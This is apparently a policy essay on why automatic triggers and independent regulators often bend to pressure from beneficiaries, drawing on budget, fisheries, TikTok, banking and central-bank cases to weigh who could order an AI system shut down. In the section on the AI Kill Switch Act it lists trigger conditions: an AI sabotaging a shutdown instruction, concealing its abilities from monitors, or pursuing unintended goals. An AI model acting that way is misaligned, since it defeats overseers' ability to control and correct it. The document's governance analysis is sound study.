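The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set annual limits on the US federal deficit, falling from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the limit, automatic cuts known as a sequester would make up the difference, half from defence and half from other programmes. From the second year, the law allowed a margin of $10 billion. Its sponsors hoped the cuts would never be used and expected the threat of them to force Congress and President Reagan to agree on a budget.

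Almost everyone who received federal money had a reason to oppose a sequester, and some secured protection in advance. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) lists Social Security, Medicaid and food stamps among the exempt programmes. The exemptions meant deeper cuts for everything else and gave defenders of the exempt programmes less reason to compromise.

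The deficit measurement was easy to manipulate. Officials estimated the deficit in August and updated the estimate in October only for new laws, without revising the economic forecast. An agency could delay a payment until after the measured period, and the government could sell an asset to lower one year's deficit without changing its spending habits.

In July 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the mechanism because it gave executive power to the head of GAO, whom Congress could remove. Congress restored it in 1987 but transferred the decisive estimate to the Office of Management and Budget, which works for the president. Congress also raised the limit for 1988 from $108 billion to $144 billion and the limit for 1989 from $72 billion to $136 billion, and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993.

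The trigger fired three times under the deficit targets, with initial savings of $11.7 billion to $20 billion each time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act*. Congress later reduced or cancelled some of these savings. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that a later law rescinded the 1988 cuts and Congress met the looser 1989 target with little effort. The 1990 deficit reached about $221 billion, more than twice the revised target of $100 billion.

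In 1990, Congress replaced the deficit targets with limits on the spending it approved each year and a requirement to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits. These rules are a useful comparison because they applied to legislators' own decisions. The deficit also depended on the economy, so under the old targets a recession could trigger cuts at the worst time. The 1985 law allowed a suspension in a recession, but only if Congress voted for one. The new rules also protected savings the parties had already agreed on, rather than trying to force an agreement. They worked better for most of the 1990s, helped by a growing economy. But in 2000, with the budget in surplus, Congress passed provisions to avoid cuts of $6.8 billion and $10.5 billion.

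### Medicare cuts that piled up

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, had a similar trigger for doctors' fees. A 1997 law set a target for total spending on doctors' services, based partly on economic growth. If spending exceeded the target, a formula reduced the fee for every service. The formula was also designed to recover past overspending, so when Congress postponed a cut, the formula required one later, usually larger.

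Doctors' associations opposed the cuts and warned that members would stop accepting Medicare patients. This gave millions of older voters a reason to take the doctors' side. A cut of about 5% took effect in 2002. Congress then passed 17 laws to postpone or replace later cuts, and by 2015 the cut due under the formula had reached 21%. That April, large majorities of both parties voted to repeal the formula.

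The formula failed partly because no individual doctor could prevent a cut. A doctor who ordered fewer tests lost the income from them but had almost no effect on the national total, so Olson's theory would predict little restraint. The growing backlog of postponed cuts also made each cut harder to accept than the last. The rule still had some effect, since Congress usually found savings elsewhere to pay for each postponement, which suggests that a threatened cut may lead a legislature to save money even when it refuses to make the cut itself.

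### Catch limits in the United States and Europe

Fishing fleets lose income as soon as a limit takes effect, while the benefit of a larger fish stock comes years later and goes partly to their competitors. Regional councils, whose members include people from the industry, manage US fisheries. Before 2006, they could allow catches above the level their scientists advised. A 2006 law required annual catch limits for nearly all federally managed stocks by 2011. A council's limit may not exceed its scientific committee's recommendation. If the fleet exceeds the limit, measures such as closing the season early or reducing the next year's catch must follow.

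The rule has mostly held. The US fisheries service found that about 83% of the stocks it could assess were free from overfishing in 2007, and 94% in 2023. But officials have sometimes yielded to pressure. In 2017 the Commerce Department extended the red snapper season for private anglers in the Gulf of Mexico from three days to 42, although it expected the catch to exceed the limit.

In the European Union, ministers negotiate most quotas in Brussels each December after receiving scientific advice. Each minister has a reason to seek a larger quota for their own country. Griffin Carpenter and colleagues found in *Landing the blame* (2016) that ministers exceeded the advice for about seven in ten quotas between 2001 and 2015, by an average of 20%. A 2013 reform required them to end overfishing by 2020, but they missed the deadline.

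Even so, overfishing in Europe has declined, from roughly three-quarters of the assessed stocks in the north-east Atlantic in the early 2000s to about a third by the early 2020s. The contrast with the United States is therefore weaker than one would expect from the two procedures. The binding limit probably helped, but it cannot account for the whole difference, because Europe shares many stocks with Norway and Britain, and the US had already begun to rebuild depleted stocks under a 1996 law.

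### The TikTok deadline

In April 2024 President Biden signed a law that gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell the video app's US business. If ByteDance missed the deadline, app stores and hosting companies that continued to serve the app would face fines of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the fines could in theory have reached $850 billion. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but only after certifying that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place.

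TikTok had already used its app to ask people to call their representatives. The calls overwhelmed congressional offices, but a House committee approved the bill unanimously the same day. ByteDance then sued, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025.

TikTok shut down in the United States late on 18 January and returned the next day, after Donald Trump promised not to enforce the ban. On 20 January, his first day back in office, he told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. Further orders extended the reprieve to about a year. The law allowed only one extension, of 90 days, and no sale had met the conditions for it when the deadline passed. Only the attorney general could sue to collect the fines, so the president could stop enforcement without Congress repealing the law. Apple and Google restored the app to their stores in February, after the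 attorney general assured them that they would not be liable.

In January 2026, a new joint venture took over TikTok's US app, with Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX holding 15% each and ByteDance keeping 19.9%. Trump had declared that the arrangement satisfied the law. Critics doubted this because the law ruled out cooperation with ByteDance on the video recommendation algorithm, which the venture was to license from ByteDance and retrain. The threat of a ban did change who owned the app, but a year after the deadline and perhaps on easier terms than Congress had set.

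India banned TikTok in June 2020, when it had around 200 million users there, and the ban was still in force five years later. A shutdown is therefore possible even when an app has many users. The Indian government acted suddenly, after a deadly border clash with China, and stood by its decision. The American deadline, by contrast, gave beneficiaries nine months to organise and fell one day before the inauguration of a new president who had campaigned as a defender of the app.

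### When people run from the trigger

A trigger can also cause some of the damage it was meant to prevent. Money market funds lend for short periods to governments, banks and companies, and their investors treat them much like bank accounts. Under rules the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2014, many funds could charge a withdrawal fee of up to 2% or suspend withdrawals for up to ten working days if the assets they could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of the total.

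Suppose a fund has $100 million, of which $40 million is liquid, and pays departing investors from the liquid part. Once they have withdrawn a little over $14 million, the liquid share drops below 30%. Investors can withdraw that much freely, but may be unable to withdraw the rest. Funds published their liquid share every day, so each investor could see the threshold approaching and had a reason to leave before the others.

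In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors withdrew about 30% of the money in publicly offered institutional funds that lend mainly to companies and banks. In *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*, Lei Li and colleagues (2021) found heavier withdrawals from funds closer to the threshold and concluded that the rule might have made the run worse. Investors might have left the least liquid funds even without the rule, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Only one such fund fell below the 30% threshold, and it did not restrict withdrawals. The Federal Reserve stepped in to support the market.

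In 2023 the SEC stopped tying restrictions on withdrawals to the 30% threshold and ended funds' general power to suspend withdrawals. It required funds to hold more liquid assets. It also required some funds to charge a fee on days when net withdrawals exceed 5% of assets, unless the cost to the fund is negligible. Investors find the 5% trigger harder to anticipate than the 30% threshold because it depends on how much others withdraw that day.

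For an AI system, an early exit might be helpful. If the twelve hospitals saw the prescription checker's error rate approaching the threshold, they could train staff or test another product, which would make the checker easier to remove. The money market funds got into trouble because each withdrawal left the remaining investors worse off. Something similar could happen if thousands of customers left one AI model at once and competed for its rivals' limited capacity.

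### Conditions that separate the cases

| Trigger | Who measures | Who loses when it fires | What an override needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | The bank, checked by examiners | Mostly one bank's owners and staff | Two agencies, every 90 days | Held, but fired late |
| Deficit targets | The president's budget office from 1987 | Many programmes at once | An act of Congress | Relaxed, then replaced |
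| Medicare fees | Government officials | All participating doctors | An act of Congress | One cut, then repeated delays |
| US catch limits | Scientific committees | One fishery | A federal exception or new law | Mostly held |
| TikTok deadline | Nobody, as it is a date | 170 million users | The president's inaction | Not enforced for a year |
| Money market funds | The fund | Investors who stay | Nothing, as restrictions are optional | Probably hastened withdrawals |

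A clear measurement is useful but far from enough. The TikTok deadline failed even though nobody could dispute whether 19 January had arrived. Bank capital is also a precise number, but it shows the danger too late, as a count of injured patients would in the hospital rule.

Independent measurement helped in banking and probably in US fisheries. It would not have saved the Medicare formula, because Congress accepted the figures but rejected the consequences. In that case, the size of the loss imposed at once seems to have mattered more. Regulators close banks one at a time, and insurance protects most depositors. Catch limits usually affect one fishery. The budget and Medicare rules threatened large groups at once, and the TikTok law threatened every user on the same day. Even the banking rule may be weaker for large institutions, since some officials and an industry group told GAO that large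 banks were more likely to receive money or extra time.

The difficulty of repealing a trigger is a poor guide to whether it will survive. Passing an act of Congress is supposed to be hard, but Congress passed 17 postponements for doctors because both parties supported them. The banking override requires no legislation, yet it has been a stronger barrier. Named officials in two agencies must justify each delay, and their permission expires if they do nothing. The TikTok law set strict conditions for an extension, but nobody outside the administration could readily make the president follow them.

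These conditions overlap, and six cases are too few to establish which matters most, but the cases do suggest that a stop rule for one hospital network's model is more likely to work than a rule that would switch off a chatbot with a billion users overnight. For the chatbot, lawmakers could copy the banking rule's graduated steps and bar new customers, or block the most dangerous uses, well before the threshold for a full shutdown. They could also let an outside body sue a regulator that ignored the trigger.

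## Independent agencies: who would hold the power and what protects them

The banking and TikTok cases show that even a rule set in advance depends on who applies it. Many faults in AI systems will also fit no existing rule, so somebody will have to use judgement. The second design, an agency with a protected mandate, is meant to keep beneficiary pressure from distorting that judgement.

### Six parts of a protected mandate

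Suppose a five-member commission, instead of the health minister, decides whether the twelve hospitals must switch off their prescription checker. The developer can no longer keep the checker running just by persuading the minister, but it can still ask the minister to dismiss the commissioners or cut their budget. Each protection in the commission's mandate blocks a different form of pressure.

| Part | Pressure it blocks | What can still get through |
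|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | A new government replacing every member at once | A member's hope of reappointment |
| Removal only for cause | Dismissal over an unwelcome decision | A pretext, such as an old financial mistake |
| Own funding | Budget cuts after an unpopular order | A head who declines to spend the money |
| Single safety duty | Demands to protect jobs or growth instead | Disputes over what counts as safety |
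| Limits on later industry jobs | The prospect of a well-paid post with the developer | Work for the developer's lawyers or consultants |
| Published reasons | Private deals and unexplained forbearance | Reasons written to fit a deal |

Staggered terms slow a political takeover. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, has seven governors with 14-year terms, so one term ends every two years. If nobody resigns early, a president who cannot dismiss governors fills two seats in a four-year term and needs about eight years to appoint a majority.

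Protection from dismissal matters even when nobody tries to dismiss an official. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a US Supreme Court case about a Federal Reserve governor, the majority reasoned that if any alleged misstep could justify removal, the threat would weigh on a governor's every vote.

A single safety duty needs careful wording. In the earlier model, stopping the checker cost society $12 million. Suppose $7 million of that is harm to patients from cancelled operations, and the rest is lost money. A commission that could consider only safety would stop the checker once the expected harm from leaving it running passed $7 million, when it should wait until $12 million. This bias would offset some pressure from lobbying. If lobbying led the commission to overweight the harm from cancelled operations by about 70%, its threshold would be back at about $12 million. But if the duty also excluded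 the harm from cancelled operations, the commission could hurt more patients than it protected.

Published reasons help most if the commission must also explain a decision not to act. Otherwise an order attracts scrutiny and forbearance attracts none.

### Independence on paper and in practice

In 1992 the economist Alex Cukierman and colleagues compared central banks across countries. Rich countries whose central banks had stronger legal protection tended to have lower inflation. Developing countries showed no such pattern, but those that often replaced their central bank governors tended to have high inflation. How long officials actually stay in office can therefore be a better guide to their independence than the term the law gives them.

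American agencies show a similar gap between legal and practical independence. An essay on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, calls the connection between the two "tenuous". The Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* reports that President Trump's dismissals, together with resignations, left some federal boards without enough members to act. A beneficiary who wants to prevent a shutdown may therefore not need to influence a board's members, because a board with too many empty seats could not order the shutdown.

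Legal protection for the members also leaves them open to other kinds of pressure. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* notes that a president who cannot remove a Federal Reserve governor still has other ways to press for lower interest rates. A commission with a perfect mandate could likewise face public attacks, or a threat to repeal the law that created it. Its record would be the best evidence of its independence: whether members serve their full terms, how long seats stay empty, and whether it has ever ruled against a company the government favours.

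### Who can order an AI system off in late 2026

Seven of the forty AI governance instruments in Perez's survey have binding stopping requirements: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Perez found that only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide a way to stop a system in operation. The other four target a service or its use. The remaining 33 instruments either do not mention halting or lack legal force when they do.

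| Holder | When it can act | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | When it judges action necessary and appropriate | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model |
| EU national authorities | When a system breaks the rules or is a risk despite obeying them | Correction, withdrawal or recall of the system |
| Head of any central Korean agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | Emergency shutdown of a service |
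| Korea's science minister | After finding a breach of safety duties | An end to the breach |
| Chinese regulators | When a provider refuses to correct a fault, or the case is serious | Suspension of a service |
| Vietnamese state agencies | After a serious incident | Temporary suspension or recall |

California's law has a much narrower purpose. A provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has disabled the labels that identify AI-generated content. The state's attorney general can sue to make the customer stop using the system, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

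The European Commission has the clearest power over the models themselves. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about eleven days' revenue), whichever is higher.

Commissioners have more protection than most ministers. They serve five-year terms, the EU treaties forbid them to take instructions from governments, and no national government can recall its own commissioner. However, the Commission's president can require a commissioner to resign, and the European Parliament can dismiss all of them together. The Commission also has duties besides safety. It promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, so an American government could respond to an order against an American model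 by threatening tariffs.

Article 93 also allows the Commission's AI Office to open a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, and the Commission can accept binding commitments instead of a withdrawal. This could get a fault fixed quickly, but it also gives the provider a chance to negotiate its way out of a shutdown.

In Korea, a person who receives an emergency shutdown request must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government with no institution to organise its use. Beneficiaries would struggle to win over every agency head, but each head can leave an unpopular decision to another. The science minister's power is more focused, but it is available only after an investigation, and the same ministry is responsible for developing the AI industry.

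Chinese companies have little chance of defeating a regulator in court or through a public campaign. This protects the regulator from pressure by companies but not by the political leadership, which wants both to control information and to have a strong AI industry. Perez notes that the Chinese rules were built to control information. The regulator can therefore credibly order a company to suspend a service over illegal content, but it is harder to predict whether it would do so over a dangerous capability in a favoured company's model.

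The United States has no dedicated power to shut down an AI system. The June order against Anthropic used export controls, which a member of the president's cabinet administers. Executive Order 14,409, signed the week before, set up voluntary testing and disclaimed any licensing requirement. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents but do not let anyone interrupt the model involved. In September 2026 the president and executives from six companies signed a voluntary accord that covers controls and audits but not halting a system.

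### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the US House of Representatives as H.R. 9917, would create such a power. It would apply to an AI system if developing it used more than $100 million worth of computing, at US cloud prices, and if its operator offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Operators would have to maintain the ability to stop the model producing output, cut off users and shut the system down. The bill exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial use.

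The secretary of homeland security could issue an order after determining that one of these had occurred outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with it
- unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or did at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
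- a loss of control, in which the system pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement. The order must be proportionate and could be as mild as suspending certain accounts.

These conditions can be met only after something has gone wrong. If the hospitals' prescription checker ran on a covered model and missed dangerous combinations through ordinary error, the secretary might be unable to act until the tenth death. The July attack on Hugging Face might not count either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

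Breaking the bill's general requirements could cost a company $2 million a day, and defying an order could cost it $20 million a day. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the larger fine would take less than a quarter of a similar-sized company's revenue. That fine alone would be a weak deterrent. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue, and a company that defied a judge would risk being held in contempt of court.

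A cabinet secretary has almost none of the six protections. The president can dismiss the secretary at any time, Congress sets the department's budget each year, and the department is responsible for borders and disaster relief as well. The bill requires a report to Congress on each order, but it doesn't require public reasons or an explanation when the secretary decides not to act. But a secretary can move quickly, has access to secret intelligence, and is someone voters can blame.

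On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. It has a Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, and a Republican co-sponsor. Lieu, who joins his party's House leadership in January, wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to introduce it again.

### Two Supreme Court decisions

Congress could give the power to an independent commission instead, but such commissions have lost most of the protection they once had. For 91 years the leading case was *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which let Congress bar presidents from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with [his] Administration's priorities", and Slaughter sued.

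On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority held that the constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss those who use it on his behalf. An agency exercises executive power when it applies a law to private parties, for example by making binding rules, deciding cases or suing. An order to switch off a company's AI system would almost certainly count as an exercise of executive power, so the president could dismiss an official who issued one and refused to withdraw it.

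The majority also argued that independence moves political influence elsewhere instead of removing it, because an agency free of the president tends to become more obedient to Congress, and that voters cannot tell whom to blame for the agency's decisions. This objection applies to shutdowns too, because members of Congress hear from developers as often as presidents do. The dissenting judges replied that the ruling upset well over a century of practice. The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (2026) criticizes the majority's account of history.

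*Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, reached the opposite result for the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor, over alleged false statements in mortgage documents. The court let her stay in office while her case continues, because the president had not given her the evidence and a chance to respond. It also held that protecting governors from dismissal is constitutional, because the country's first national banks, which Congress founded in 1791 and 1816, were also free of presidential control. The court did not decide whether the president has good cause to remove Cook.

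An AI agency has no comparable predecessor from the 1790s. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far, and suggests that courts may look for similar precedents in later cases. Congress also could not easily use the exception by giving the Federal Reserve power over AI. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* quotes the court's warning that Congress may not assign the Federal Reserve powers "attenuated from monetary policy".

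### What could still protect an American agency

Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, concludes that the decision rules out an independent federal AI agency. That is right for an agency that gives orders, but Congress may still be able to protect the people who assess the danger from being dismissed. The Slaughter majority noted that earlier cases treated investigating and informing as different from enforcing, and it left open how far that difference goes. Congress could therefore try to create a protected body that tests AI systems and publishes the results, and leave shutdown orders to an official the president can dismiss. The president could still decline to have a dangerous system shut down, but the finding that it was dangerous would already be public.

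The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, could become such a body. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that establishing it in statute would partly protect it from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. Its staff's protection from dismissal is less certain because *Slaughter* did not settle the position of junior officials and civil servants, according to a Lawfare analysis.

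Independent funding also remains lawful. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve rather than from annual budgets. But in 2025 a new acting head chosen by the president declined to request the bureau's next instalment. Independent funding protects an agency from Congress but does little against a leader who does not want the agency to act.

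Congress can also regulate procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote, so that the president's party cannot act alone. For a shutdown agency, the effect depends on what happens when the commission does not act. If the commission must vote to stop a system, a supermajority rule helps beneficiaries, who need to win over only a minority of members to block a shutdown. If a system's permission lapses unless the commission votes to renew it, the same rule makes a shutdown more likely. A president who left seats empty would then shut systems down, possibly including many safe ones, instead of keeping them on.

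Federal judges have the strongest protection, because they serve for life and the president cannot dismiss them. However, courts are better at reviewing an agency's orders than at forcing the agency to issue them. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), US courts have generally presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. People endangered by an agency's decision not to shut down an AI system therefore usually cannot challenge that decision in court, whereas a developer can challenge a shutdown. Congress could change this for AI by stating when an agency must act and who may sue if it does not.

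*Slaughter* concerns the president's control of federal officials, so states can still create independent agencies if their own constitutions allow it. In most states, voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor. A state order might reach only users in that state, though in a large state even that could be costly for a developer. Congress may also override state law. The FRONTIER Act, another bill before the House, would bar states from adding some obligations for AI developers, although one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping stricter state laws. A Lawfare article reports that the FTC, in a statement that closely follows the president's AI agenda, has asserted that its founding law could displace certain state AI laws. One would expect this alignment from commissioners whom the president can dismiss, though they may simply agree with him.

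Private regulators are another possibility. Hadfield (2026) proposes "regulatory markets", in which private companies deliver regulatory services for AI. Keeping a model in use could require a certificate from one of these companies. The president could not dismiss their staff, but developers free to choose might pick the most lenient certifier, and the government could still pressure certifiers through their licences. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues for spreading oversight among several independent bodies, because laws that depend on a cooperative executive are brittle. It would then do less damage if any one body declined to act, but a developer might also face contradictory orders.

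Some critics would prefer not to create a federal agency. The Cato Institute (2026) warns that letting an agency decide when a model is safe enough for release would probably lead to capture and political misuse. An article in War on the Rocks replies that without an institution, companies' unverified claims already determine public decisions, as in the June dispute. Both dangers are real, and a body that published its tests would reduce both, because outsiders could check the government's reasons as well as the company's.

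### Trusts and committees inside companies

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body intended to put safety or the public interest ahead of profit. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors and, over time, a majority. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees choose their successors.

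The trust cannot order a model shut down. It can elect directors, who can instruct the managers to withdraw the model. That may be too slow in an emergency, although managers who expect to answer to such a board may act earlier. Trustees serve only one-year terms, and under the 2023 design a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The investors whom the trust should be able to resist could therefore weaken it.

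OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power because it can halt a release. The company formed the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and four months later made it independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the non-profit foundation that controls the company. In agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI confirmed that the committee could require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

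The foundation's board appoints the committee from its own members, most of whom also sit on the company's board. A committee member who had to halt a release might therefore face colleagues responsible for the company's revenue. The agreements also focus on new releases, but beneficiaries will fight hardest for a model already in use.

State officials can enforce the OpenAI agreements, which gives the committee some outside support. But neither company's body has its own funding or has to publish its reasons for letting a model continue. OpenAI's board also showed in 2023 that secure seats are not enough when employees can leave. Both bodies are useful as an additional way to stop a system, but they are a poor substitute for an authority outside the company.

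### Should a company have a veto?

The argument against a veto is that a developer would refuse consent, however strong the evidence, if it would lose revenue from a shutdown and would not have to pay for the harm from leaving the system on. Even a right to delay would be valuable to it, because dependence on the system grows in the meantime. The EU's voluntary code of practice already leaves a similar judgement to companies. Those that sign it promise to withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, but they decide for themselves whether the risks are acceptable.

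The argument for keeping shutdown decisions close to the engineers is that outsiders may stop the wrong thing or act too late. The June order, aimed at foreign users, took Anthropic's models away from everyone. AI agents are even harder to stop. Perez lists six places to interrupt one, including the model, its connections to other software, the servers and the power supply, and different companies usually control them. If the authority stops only the model, instructions the agent has already sent may still take effect. If it cuts the power, it may destroy records that investigators need. The developer also sees trouble first, and an attack by software can be over before an official has read the report.

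These are good reasons to consult the company and to let its engineers stop a system on their own initiative, but not to let the company block a stop. The authority could decide whether the system must stop and give the engineers a short deadline to propose the safest way to do it, while keeping the power to impose its own method if they stalled. It would also need specialists to judge the proposal and confirm that the system had stopped. Developers can pay these specialists far more than a government does, and a strict ban on later industry jobs would make them even harder to recruit. A shorter ban, with pay during the waiting period, might be a better compromise for technical staff than for the commissioners who sign the orders.

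## How independent regulators have behaved when closure was costly

Legal independence makes it harder to punish officials for an unpopular closure, but it doesn't ensure that they will order one. Regulators of banks, reactors, medicines and aircraft have often had to choose between causing an immediate, visible loss and tolerating a danger they could not prove. Some were legally independent and others were not, so their records give some idea of how much independence matters. However, most research on independence concerns central banks, which set interest rates and rarely order closures.

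### Independence and inflation

When a central bank raises interest rates, borrowers pay more and some people lose their jobs, while the benefit of lower inflation comes later. A government facing an election would rather delay the increase, a temptation that Rogoff's strict central banker was meant to resist. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) compared sixteen rich countries and found that inflation was higher and less stable where politicians controlled the central bank. They found little difference in growth or unemployment, so independence seemed to lower inflation without lasting economic harm.

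Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, combined 59 studies of whether central bank independence affects inflation. They found significant publication bias (studies with striking results were more likely to be published), but also a genuine effect. But combining studies cannot remove an error that all of them share. For example, a country whose voters hate inflation may create an independent central bank and also keep prices stable for other reasons.

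Newer studies try to separate the two explanations. Most still find an effect, though often a smaller one, according to Nagel's *Central bank independence* (2026). The effect also varies widely, and one study Nagel cites found it to be significant in only a minority of more than 100 countries. Nagel is president of Germany's central bank, so he has an interest in the conclusion. The European Central Bank has the same interest. It published an analysis of 155 central banks over 50 years, which found that the independent ones controlled inflation better (Cyprus Mail, *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability*, 2026).

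*The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) looks at who runs central banks rather than what the law says. It examines 132 changes of governor in 28 economies since 2000 and uses news reports to identify the politically motivated ones, such as when a government forced out a governor or appointed an ally. After these politically motivated changes were announced, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster for a time. When the new governor also held unorthodox views, long-term inflation expectations rose by one percentage point more than in a comparison group.

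Long-term inflation expectations were further above the target in countries with frequent political appointments, but were not clearly related to legal independence. The estimates control for earlier economic trends, so it is plausible that the appointments raised expectations. However, a government might also replace a governor because it foresees trouble that the data do not yet show.

Legal protection doesn't stop politicians from trying to influence a central bank. According to SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, about 10% of 118 central banks, including some with strong legal independence, came under political pressure in an average year of the 2010s.

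### A constituency for unpopular decisions

Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, objected that a central bank's independence cannot sustain itself. Fighting inflation hurts people, and a government can ignore or change the law that protects the bank. The bank therefore needs a powerful group that wants stable prices and will defend the bank when its decisions hurt people. Posen argued that this group is usually the financial industry.

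To test the idea, Posen scored each country on how effectively its financial industry could oppose inflation. A country got one point if its banks could also sell securities or insurance, which made the industry more likely to have a common interest. It got a second if the central bank did not supervise banks, which removed a source of conflict between the two. It got a third if it was a federal state, where Posen expected national lobbies to have more influence over national issues. Posen then subtracted the probability that two randomly chosen legislators belonged to different parties, since a fragmented legislature favours local interests. A country with all three features and two equally large parties would score 2.5.

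Across seventeen rich countries from the 1950s to the 1980s, those with higher scores tended to have greater legal independence and lower inflation. Each standard deviation increase in the score corresponded to annual inflation about 1.3 percentage points lower. Once Posen controlled for the score, legal independence no longer predicted inflation. The pattern was weaker in a sample of 32 countries that included developing ones. The score is a rough measure of political support, and it may reflect other differences between countries. Posen concluded that independence works only when a group defends it.

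Such a group can also change sides. Brazil scored well above average, but during a long period of very high inflation its banks had built branches and computer systems to profit from it. Their profits fell when a new currency brought inflation down in 1994. An industry that has adapted to weak safety rules may likewise oppose an agency that starts to enforce them.

Investors still seem to dislike attacks on a central bank. Nagel describes research by two Bundesbank economists on President Trump's criticism of the Federal Reserve since 2025, which found that share prices and the dollar fell when the pressure increased. If a president threatened an AI agency over a shutdown, the developer's shares would probably rise instead.

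It is less clear who would defend an AI agency. Insurers that had to pay for accidents might, and so might companies harmed by AI systems. A developer could welcome the shutdown of a rival's model but would have reason to oppose a general power that might later apply to its own.

### How far interest rates resemble a shutdown

Raising interest rates and shutting down an AI system both hurt people now to prevent a harm they may never see. But a central bank can raise rates by a quarter of a percentage point, watch the effects and change course a few weeks later. A shutdown is a much larger step, and customers may have left for good by the time the authority reverses it. A central bank also makes many similar decisions, and the public can compare its record with published inflation figures. An AI authority would have a much shorter record and nothing comparable to check it against.

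The source of the pressure differs too. A central bank mainly has to resist the government, and if Posen is right, it often has the financial industry's support. An AI authority would have to resist the AI industry as well. The research is good evidence that protection from politicians can change an official's decisions, but the same protection would probably work less well against a developer than the research suggests.

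### Banks that fail after the election

Bank closures are a closer parallel. In *The Politics of Bank Failures* (2005), Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç studied 164 large private banks in 21 emerging economies. Forty of the banks failed between 1994 and 2000. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or cancel its licence before an election than after one. The difference remained after Brown and Dinç accounted for the condition of the banks and the economy, and for elections called early. This is evidence that elections caused the difference, though 40 failures is a small sample.

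Liu and Ngo (2014), in *Elections, political competition and bank failure*, compared the timing of bank failures in the United States with elections for state governor. They followed 22,230 commercial banks from 1976 to 2010, of which 1,966 failed. A bank was about 45% less likely to fail in the year before an election. The reduction was more than twice as large where the governor's party controlled both houses of the state legislature, and these states accounted for the whole effect.

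The law fixes the dates of these elections, so weak banks cannot have affected their timing. The finding is therefore strong evidence that elections delay failures, but weaker evidence that governors are responsible. Governors have more influence over state-chartered banks than over federally chartered ones, yet the estimated effect was not much smaller for federal banks. The estimate for federal banks was too imprecise to be statistically significant, however. Most states also elect their governors in the same years as Congress, so members of Congress may have applied some of the pressure.

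The simple counts also depend on the period. In normal years between 1934 and 2012, 236 banks and savings institutions failed in the year before an election and 386 in the year after. During the two big banking crises, more failed before elections (705) than after (577). Liu and Ngo suggest that politicians can blame a crisis for failures and that severe failures are harder for them to delay.

Besides delaying a closure, regulators could avoid one by arranging a rescue that let the bank keep its charter. In normal years, the FDIC arranged 82 such rescues in the year before an election and 47 in the year after. An AI authority under similar pressure might approve a last-minute repair plan instead of openly refusing to act.

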